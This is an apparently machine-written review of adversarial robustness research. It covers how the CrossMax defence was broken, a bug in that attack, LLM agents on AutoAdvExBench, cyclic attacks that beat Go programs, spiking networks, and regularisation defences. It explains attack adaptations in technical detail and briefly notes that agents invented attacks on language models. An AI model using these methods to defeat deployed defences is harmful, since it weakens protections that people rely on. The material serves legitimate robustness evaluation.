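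A voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions in three steps. First, it subtracts each predictor's highest score from all its scores, so that no predictor can dominate just because its scores are large. Next, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any predictor gives that class from every predictor's score for it. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the *k*-th highest when the predictors are layers of one network, and chooses the class with the highest result. The rule is based on Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

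Suppose there are three predictors, and an attacker has completely fooled predictor C:

| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Cat after the first step | Dog after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Combined score | 3.7 (mean) | 8.7 (mean) | 0 (median) | −2 (median) |

Ordinary averaging gives "dog", because C's score of 20 outweighs the others. CrossMax gives "cat". (The second step changes nothing here, since the highest score in each column is already zero.)

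The median also makes the model harder to attack with gradients. In the example, the final score for "dog" depends only on predictor A, so its gradient contains no information about how to fool B. When the image changes, a different predictor may become the median, and the gradient abruptly changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. It may well obstruct PGD, but adversarial examples may still exist.

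They were also confident because attacks on the model produced changes that looked to people like the target class rather than noise, and they hypothesised that models that behaved this way would be robust. However, the model's randomness made its AutoAttack score less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues re-examined the defence in a paper first titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Plots of the loss around test images were full of spikes. The original evaluation also passed only 60% of the unit tests in which Zimmermann and colleagues plant adversarial examples, and the pass mark is 95%.

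The new attacks used 100 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD. This was a smaller demonstration version of the defence, which partly explains the gap from the original 72%. The lower accuracy under PGD, the simpler attack, was itself a warning sign.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted PGD to the defence. They attacked a copy of the model without the CrossMax vote, averaged the gradients over the random noise, and repeated the attack in several rounds, keeping the most successful images. As they combined these changes, accuracy fell to 32.6%, then 27.5%, and finally 11.3%. The figure of 10.9% in the first section comes from a second attack, based on Auto-PGD. With only 100 images, the margin of error on 11.3% is about six points, much smaller than the total drop of about 50 points.

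### A bug in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. In December, Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two developers, failed to reproduce this result using code that tracked the size of every change. Fort (2025) explains why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

The attack ran in rounds, and the PGD code correctly kept each round's changes within 8/255 of the image it received. But from the second round onwards, it received the altered image from the previous round instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. In Fort's replication, they reached 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default setting of 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255, and one published example reached 83/255, which is large enough for anyone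 to see.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error as soon as Fort reported it, and the figures in the previous section come from their corrected version. The group included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had already broken many defences, so experience does not prevent such mistakes. They recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate script that shares no code with the attack, so that a bug in the attack cannot affect the check. The script should load the original images from the dataset, measure the largest difference in any colour value, and run the unmodified model on the saved images.

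Fort also argued that the defence remained fairly robust. With a stronger version that used predictions from all 54 layers of a large network, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the budget. The original paper had reported 48%.

He added that many of the images that still fooled the model also look different to people. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two of them and a short list of possible classes. Most people took an altered house for a road, as the model did, and an altered sea for a mountain. It is unfair to count "road" as a mistake if the image really looks like a road.

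But we can't tell how often this happens from two images and a short list of answers. If the share is close to the tenth that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, it explains only a small part of the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%. A tester could find out by showing people a random sample of the successful attack images, without a shortened list of classes, and reporting how many they still label correctly.

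### How far AI agents can do this work

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language-model agents could automate them. The benchmark has 24 defences rewritten in short, clear code as exercises for a self-study course, and 51 implementations from real research projects. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

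The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the exercises poorly predicted results on real code. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75% and 79%, but 13% and 30% of the real defences.

The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* shows where the agents got stuck. It divides the task into four steps: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying a one-step attack, and extending that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. When it could run a defence but not make it differentiable, this was usually because a component had no obvious substitute gradient. In one case, it wrote a replacement gradient that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD failed because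 of gradient masking, the agent never found the right remedy.

Some of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a tester can easily run an agent alongside other attacks. The separate script can confirm a successful attack, but the tester learns little from a failed one, especially against a defence with masked gradients.

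These results are old by the standards of the field, and today's agents can probably break more than 37% of the real defences. More recent studies cover related tasks. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to tune and combine three standard attacks on image classifiers, but did not test the attacks against defences. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to the code of those methods, so a tester who uses an agent should give it a library of working attacks to build on.

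## What tests of architecture have found

The tests in this section compare whole architectures, vary single components such as the activation function, and attack two unusual kinds of system, programs that play Go and networks whose units communicate in spikes. The broadest evidence comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which covers pretrained image models adapted to a new task.

### Forty pretrained image models

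The researchers started with 40 pretrained models covering 19 architectures. They adapted each model using every combination of two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols (training all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for five epochs, or only the last layer for 50 epochs). They repeated this on six datasets, which produced 1,440 classifiers, and tested each classifier in five ways, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

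Three of the five tests attack the model with AutoAttack, under the ℓ∞ norm at 4/255, under ℓ2 at 2.0, and under ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes, at 75. The other two measure accuracy on clean images and on images with ordinary damage such as blur, snow or JPEG compression. All the training used an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 results show whether the protection carries over to kinds of attack not used in training.

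The best classifier was ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. It had supervised pretraining on labelled images from ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. After 50 epochs of training all its weights with TRADES, its accuracy averaged 66.0% over the five tests and six datasets. Convolutional networks came first on every dataset. The best hybrid of convolution and attention averaged 62.9%, and the best attention-only model averaged 60.2%.

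The study concludes that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often perform best. But its detailed results show that pretraining matters at least as much as the type of architecture. These are averages for models of 80 to 90 million parameters, all adapted with TRADES for 50 epochs:

| Architecture | Type | Pretraining data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k | 66.0% |
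| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Captioned web images | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | ImageNet | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | Captioned web images, then two versions of ImageNet | 48.8% |
| Swin-Base | Attention | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 60.2% |
| ViT-Base | Attention | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 25.9% |

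Changing the pretraining of ConvNeXt-Base moves its score by up to 17 points. Its best version leads Swin-Base, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, by about a third of that. When both models have the same pretraining data, Swin-Base is 3.5 points ahead, although the two are almost level when the study ranks models by how many others they beat on each test. Swin-Base and the plain transformer ViT-Base differ by 34 points, even though both use attention and have the same pretraining data. Knowing only whether a model uses convolution or attention is therefore not enough to predict its robustness, which fits the earlier finding that changing an activation function could close the gap between a transformer and a convolutional network.

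Adapting models with less compute gave much worse results. The best averages were about 26% with five epochs of training and 30% with only the last layer trained. Adversarially pretrained models took the top three places in both cases, but the best of them came ninth when all the weights were trained for 50 epochs.

The results apply to small datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images and to models of 5 to 90 million parameters. The researchers allowed 140 minutes of computing to tune each configuration, so they could try fewer settings for large models than for small ones. According to the appendix, they cycled through the available kinds of perturbation from one image to the next. If that means they tested each image against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the robust accuracies are too high, possibly by more for some architectures than for others.

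A developer with a few thousand labelled photographs, such as the marketplace with its ivory filter, has good reason to try several sets of pretrained weights as well as several architectures.

### Depth, width and size

Adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary between classes than ordinary training, and a larger network can fit it better. Large models also did best in the 7,200 measurements, but the benefit of size depended on the pretraining. With TRADES and ImageNet pretraining, going from ConvNeXt-Tiny (25 to 30 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-Base raised the average from 52.0% to 54.7%. With ImageNet-22k pretraining, the same change raised it from 50.2% to 66.0%. Under plain adversarial training, the gains were 0.7 points with ImageNet pretraining and 9.6 points with ImageNet-22k.

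ConvNeXt-Base is both deeper and wider than ConvNeXt-Tiny, so these figures can't separate the effects of depth and width. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy kept rising as they widened one network, which is better evidence for the effect of width alone.

Size is also a poor guide when architectures differ. CoaT-Tiny, a hybrid with 5 to 10 million parameters, averaged 52.8%. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network at least two and a half times as large, averaged 29.6% with the same loss and pretraining data.

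### Activation functions

An activation function is easier to test than a whole architecture, because a tester can replace it and leave everything else alone. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the function bends. One of their three families of functions is

$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

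With α = 1 this function is Swish, a common smooth activation, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. The second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends, is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. The tester can therefore set this maximum to any value by choosing α. For ReLU, which has a corner at zero, it is infinite.

The proposed mechanism concerns the shape of the loss during training. Take a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, correct value $y$ and loss $L=\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. For a hidden unit with input $z$, bias $b$ and output weight $v$,

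$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial b^2}=\big(v\,\sigma'(z)\big)^2+(f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z).$$

The last term is the product of the network's error and the activation function's second derivative. Suppose $v=1$, the error is 0.5 and the unit sits at $z=0$, where the slope is 0.5. Raising the second derivative from 7 to 25 then raises the loss's curvature in the direction of this bias from 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75 to 0.25 + 12.5 = 12.75. Errors stay large for much of adversarial training, so the term matters more there than in ordinary training. Earlier research has linked sharply curved losses to worse results on new images. But an activation function that hardly bends makes the network nearly linear, which limits what it can learn.

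These two effects suggest a best value somewhere in the middle, and Yu and colleagues found it between 4 and 10. The range was the same for two network sizes, for three versions of adversarial training, and for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are some of the results for a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
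|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Tuned function | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The tuned function beats ReLU by 3.4 points under attack and by 2 points on clean images, so the added robustness does not reduce accuracy. Each setting had only one training run, and picking the best of many settings exaggerates its advantage. But if runs vary by 0.18 points, as in the earlier example of plain adversarial training, the best of 50 equally good settings would score only about 0.4 points above average, far too little to explain the gain.

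The gain in robustness is better supported than the explanation for it. The curvature of the loss was lowest when the second derivative was between 4 and 10, but this was measured in networks with ordinary training, not in the adversarially trained networks whose robustness improved. The largest second derivative also doesn't predict how the standard activation functions rank. It is larger for ELU than for GELU or Swish, so ELU should do better than both, but it does the worst of the three.

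Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation here. Unlike k-winners-take-all, a smooth function generally gives an attacker more useful gradients than ReLU does.

### Three defences for Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found in 2023 that a program that loses to amateurs could beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, as an amateur would, but it does not detect the threat. Other leading Go programs have the same weakness.

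Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack and trained new attackers against each defended program. Under their threat model, an attacker can query the program's neural network on any position but cannot read its weights or compute its gradients. Each attacker learns by playing many games against a frozen copy of its target.

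KataGo's developer had already put the first defence in place. From December 2022, a small share of the games KataGo played against itself in training (0.08% at first) began from positions taken from the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

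The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. A transformer can relate distant points on the board within a single layer, so it might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer from scratch, using only games it played against itself. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

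New attackers beat all three. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examines before each move. The attackers always examined 600. KataGo is already superhuman with a search of 64. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker with that used to train its target.

| Defended program | Search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
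|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

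Most of these attacks are new versions of the cyclic one, with a different ring or a different group inside it. The differences are minor to a person, but a program trained against one version often failed against the next. The 91% result comes from a different trick, in which the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture.

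The amount of search the target does greatly affects how often an attacker wins. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when its target searched 4,096 positions per move. A different attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions, so testing only the first attacker could have overstated the protection that search gives. The nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original network beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions.

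The 467% figure for the transformer includes the 2,223 GPU-days used to train the original cyclic attacker against KataGo. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 409 more, while training the transformer itself took 563. An attacker who can download the original therefore needs about 73% of the defender's computing. This is a much larger share than for the KataGo networks, largely because the transformer had so little training.

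The transformer result rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness, because a network with no convolutional backbone, trained without any games from convolutional programs, still had it. The original attacker, without any adaptation, won 2.5% of games against the transformer when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents with the same weakness, so nothing in its training exposes the mistake.

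Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. The transformer was trained with less than 3% of the compute used for the original KataGo network, so the win rates against the two can't show which design is more robust. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also mention a hybrid of convolution and attention that handled a fixed set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size. But KataGo's record shows that a system can do well on known positions and still be vulnerable.

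### Spiking networks

A spiking neural network imitates the way nerve cells signal. Each unit adds up its inputs over several time steps in a quantity called the membrane potential. The unit outputs 1, called a spike, when the potential passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. On suitable chips this saves energy, because units that don't spike do almost no computation.

A spike is a step with no useful gradient, like the rounding in the previous section. To train such a network at all, developers replace the gradient of the step with that of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient. A common choice, for a unit whose potential is a distance $u$ from the threshold, is

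$$g(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left(1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right)}.$$

An attacker also needs a surrogate. A large α makes it match the step more closely, but the gradient almost disappears for units far from the threshold. At a distance of 1, $g$ is 0.092 with α = 2 and only 0.010 with α = 20. Backpropagation multiplies such factors over many layers, so the gradient that reaches the image can be close to zero even when a small change to the image would alter the answer.

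In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) report that some spiking networks are robust without any defence. On CIFAR-10, their best network had a clean accuracy of 73.34% and kept 40.55% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. A leading defence for spiking networks, regularised adversarial training, adds a penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify a change. It had scored 22.71% under the same attack. Luu and Luu attribute their networks' robustness to sparse gradients, meaning that the gradient is zero at many places in the network.

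Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make gradients sparser. Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), penalises membrane potentials near the firing threshold and adds noise to the units. Adding TGO to regularised adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD from 23.90% to 54.59%.

Both results could come from a weak attack, since sparse gradients also make PGD less effective. Luu and Luu acknowledge that masked gradients may have influenced their results, but argue against this because the overall size of the gradients stayed stable. However, a gradient of normal size can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. They leave stronger attacks to future work.

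Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small region, so the gradient reaches only that value. In one experiment, replacing it with average pooling made the gradients less sparse and lowered accuracy under PGD from 40.55% to 33.29%. We would expect this drop if sparse gradients protect the network, but also if they merely make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. A tester could help to separate the two explanations by making adversarial examples on the average-pooling network and trying them on the max-pooling network.

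The TGO paper contains evidence against both claims. Its undefended spiking network had 93.32% accuracy on clean inputs but 0.00% under seven-step PGD at the same budget, so spiking alone does not make a network robust. TGO's accuracy fell from 54.59% to 47.69% at ten attack steps, 38.07% at 20 and 33.13% at 40, and was still falling. On CIFAR-100, the paper also used Auto-PGD, with the gradient averaged over three random draws. TGO's lead over an older sparse-gradient method shrank from 4.5 points after seven steps to 0.3 after 40.

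Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. Their attack uses a separate α for every unit, time step and image. It keeps a running average of how far each unit's potential is from the threshold, and makes α inversely proportional to that distance. Units near the threshold therefore get a sharp, accurate surrogate, while distant units get a wide one that still carries a signal. The attack also adapts its step size for each colour value.

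They trained their own networks and attacked them at 8/255 with 100 steps. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The first two result columns use Auto-PGD, one with the surrogate from training and the other with HART, an earlier method for attacking spiking networks.

| Network | Training surrogate | HART | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.38% | 77.22% | 88.44% |
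| Regularised adversarial training | 70.81% | 73.15% | 86.44% |
| Adversarial training with a sparse-gradient penalty | 60.82% | 65.77% | 77.00% |
| TRADES | 66.27% | 70.63% | 79.56% |
| Adversarial training, parallel spiking units | 78.49% | 44.71% | 98.56% |

The last row shows that a poor attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. The network in that row uses parallel spiking units, which have no fixed threshold and no reset after a spike, and HART was designed for a different type of unit. HART's success rate is 33 points lower on this network than on the same network with standard units in the first row. The new attack's success rate is 10 points higher on the network with parallel units, where almost every attempt succeeds.

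The new attack isn't always the strongest. HART did slightly better, by 63.60% to 62.84%, when the network received its images as random spike trains. The main experiments did not include TGO or the undefended networks of Luu and Luu, so there are no direct before-and-after figures for those two claims. The experiments did include regularised adversarial training, on which the best TGO result depends, and the attack success rate against it rose by almost 16 points. Seven-step PGD with an ordinary surrogate is a much weaker test than the new attack, so neither claim is good evidence of robustness yet.

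### Which effects survive a fitted attack

The gains from size, pretraining and activation functions have held up under AutoAttack, though none of these studies adapted its attacks to the individual designs. The networks are differentiable and deterministic, and stronger attacks on such networks have usually lowered AutoAttack's accuracy figures by less than a point. The 3.4-point gain from the tuned activation function would therefore probably survive adapted attacks. The much larger gain from a bigger ConvNeXt with ImageNet-22k pretraining probably would too, provided that each image was tested against the full set of attacks. A general advantage for convolution over attention is doubtful even without adapted attacks, because it depends on which pretrained models are compared.

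Training KataGo's Go networks on attacks made them nearly immune to a known attack but only partly protected them against new ones. At a search of 4,096 visits, the best new attackers won between 59% and 75% of games against the hardened networks, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the unhardened one. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer has not been shown to provide a comparable benefit.

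Among the spiking networks with standard units, the four training methods ranked in the same order under the new attack. The sparse-gradient penalty kept most of its advantage over plain adversarial training, which fell from 14.6 to 11.4 points of success rate. The penalty therefore seems to give some protection, even though the older attacks overstated how robust all four networks were. Parallel spiking units appeared to have an advantage under HART only because the attack failed.

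## What tests of regularisation and training settings have found

Developers can change how a network learns without changing its architecture, by adding a penalty to the training loss or changing settings such as the learning rate. These changes are attractive as defences because most take far less computation than adversarial training. Some of the best-known ones failed because they made the network harder to attack with gradients without making it more robust.

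### Penalties on weights

A regularisation penalty is a term $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ added to the training loss, where $\Omega$ grows with the weights $w$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. An attacker who can change each input feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can move a linear classifier's score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so smaller weights might seem safer.

The cat-and-dog classifier from the first section shows why they may not be. Its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 away from zero, and the attacker can move them by 0.96. Halving every weight and the constant $b$ puts the scores between 0.05 and 0.45 away from zero and cuts the attacker's effect to 0.48, which is still enough to flip every image. The smallest change that flips an image is

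$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1},$$

and halving the weights halves both the top and the bottom. A penalty on weights can help only if it changes their relative sizes.

Suppose one colour value is 0.4 above mid-grey in every cat picture and 0.4 below it in every dog picture, while each of the other 3,071 values is only 0.01 above mid-grey for cats and 0.01 below it for dogs. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours weights proportional to these differences. With weights equal to these differences, and mid-grey subtracted from each value, a cat's score is $0.4^2+3071\times0.01^2\approx0.47$. The attacker can move the score by $0.0314\times(0.4+30.71)\approx0.98$, so every image is vulnerable.

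A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours putting all the weight on the first value. With a weight of 1, the score is 0.4 and the attacker can move it by only 0.03. The penalty has to match the norm that limits the attacker, and ordinary weight decay doesn't match an ℓ∞ attacker. This may be one reason generic regularisers gave no significant protection in the 2014 tests. Weight decay did matter in Pang and colleagues' experiments, but those networks also had adversarial training.

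### Defensive distillation

Multiplying a network's weights by a large number, like halving them, doesn't make the network more robust, but it can stop a gradient attack from working. Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, unintentionally scaled up the weights in this way. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

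The method trains a network with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before they become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The developers hoped these softer targets would make the second network smoother. But with $T=100$, a network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual to be equally confident. After training, the developers set $T$ back to 1 but the logits stay large, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

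In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits instead of the probabilities and succeeded on 100% of attempts, whether or not the models had been trained with distillation. A later test by Pintor and colleagues also found that distillation failed as a defence.

### Penalties on gradients and curvature

For a deep network, the effect of a small change $\delta$ on the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,$$

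where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The attacker can raise the middle term by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. A gradient penalty therefore adds $\lambda\|g\|^2$ or a similar term to the training loss, and works as a cheap approximation to adversarial training.

The approximation has two weaknesses. An overconfident network can have a low penalty without being robust, because its gradients shrink as they do in a distilled network. A small gradient at the image also doesn't rule out a steep slope a short distance away.

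Curvature penalties address the second weakness. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), penalised how much the gradient changes between an image and a nearby point. They reported 41.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein later measured 38.5% with AutoAttack, so most of the protection was real, but the original model by Mądry and colleagues did better, at 44%.

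In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues searched the perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from a straight-line prediction, and penalised that difference:

$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|.$$

A model trained with a regularisation penalty had a published robust accuracy of 52.8% on CIFAR-10, the only published figure that AutoAttack failed to lower in Croce and Hein's tests. Plain adversarial training with well-chosen weight decay reached about the same accuracy, 52.2%. The penalty works well partly because, as in adversarial training, each training step includes a search for a harmful change to the input.

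### Adversarial logit pairing

Another kind of penalty compares a network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) combined adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between the two sets of logits. The experiments were among the first to use PGD training on ImageNet, and ran on 53 machines. The reported accuracy under a white-box PGD attack was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the previous best defence.

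Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of the model trained with logit pairing to 0.6% under the same threat model by running PGD for many more steps. Their plots showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss around an image bumpier, and sometimes lowered it close to the image. A short attack could get stuck near the image, even though adversarial examples existed further away within the perturbation budget.

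Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues were more positive about one version of logit pairing in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They found that the full method could add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. Two variants that need less computation and use no adversarial examples in training only made the attacker's search harder.

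### Masked gradients in some TRADES models

TRADES uses a similar penalty, which is the second term of its training loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and $\beta$ sets how much weight it gets. TRADES has generally held up better than logit pairing, and the scores in the comparison by Pang and colleagues came from AutoAttack.

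Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES training runs scored far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, and traced the gap to gradient masking. Small batches, a low $\beta$, a high learning rate and more classes made the gap more likely. Some affected runs returned to normal as training continued.

Masked gradients can inflate a PGD score, so developers who use PGD to choose settings or checkpoints may pick a run because its gradients are masked. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-back images for each shortlisted model would catch most such cases. A tester who reports only one TRADES run should at least give both its PGD and AutoAttack scores.

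### Learning rates and two kinds of attacker

Ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, also regularise a network without an explicit penalty. When the learning rate is large, training steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training tends to find solutions where the loss curves gently as the weights change. Zimmer and Karame measured the loss on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that, in networks trained with higher learning rates, it also curved more gently as the image changed.

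They argue that such smoothness should help against query attacks. Let $c$ be the increase in loss needed for a mistake, $g$ the gradient and $\sigma$ the largest curvature. A bound from the work on curvature penalties says that a successful change must have a size of at least

$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

With $c=0.1$ and $\|g\|=1$, raising the curvature from 1 to 4 lowers this guaranteed distance from 0.08 to 0.02. Less smoothness weakens the guarantee, but a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that a smaller successful change exists.

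For transfer attacks they expect the opposite, because adversarial examples made on a smooth substitute should work less well on a rougher target. Their formal argument uses an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound is the sum of one term for the substitute and one for the target, each of the form

$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\sigma\varepsilon^2}.$$

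Here $\xi$ is the model's average loss, $L_{\min}$ is its smallest loss on any wrong label, $B$ is a limit on its gradient, and $S$ is the greatest similarity between the two models' gradients. Zimmer and Karame conclude that a less smooth target lowers the bound. But a larger $\sigma$ makes the denominator smaller, which raises the bound, so the argument works only if the gradients become dissimilar enough to outweigh this.

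Their measurements do support that part. As the target's learning rate decreased, the median similarity between its gradients and those of a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero.

### The experiments and their results

In the main experiments, Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time, and averaged three runs for each setting. They also tested ensembles of three, five or seven networks, averaging the networks' outputs. The networks in an ensemble either all trained on the full training set or each trained on a separate part of it.

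The transfer attack used ten substitutes with various architectures and default training settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. Each attack used 1,000 test images and a budget of 8/255. These are some of the results for the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Single network: clean | Transfer | Query | Three networks, separate data: clean | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
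| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

The study's headline improvements of up to 64% and 28% are percentage-point differences, and both appear in the columns for three networks. When the learning rate falls from 0.4 to 0.001, accuracy under the transfer attack rises from 2% to 66%, but clean accuracy drops by nine points. When the learning rate increases from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under the query attack rises from 20% to 48%.

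The second improvement is less useful than it sounds, because 0.1 is the default and a developer who already uses it gains nothing in these columns by going higher. Part of the 28 points may come from better training in general, since clean accuracy rises by 17 points over the same range.

Lower weight decay, lower momentum and larger batches also helped against the transfer attack, mostly in groups trained on separate data. On ImageNet, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 56% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 23%.

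### The search for a compromise

Zimmer and Karame used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, to find settings that help against both attackers. They tried 100 combinations for each kind of system, in five generations of 20. They optimised for high clean accuracy and a high score against whichever of the two attacks did more damage.

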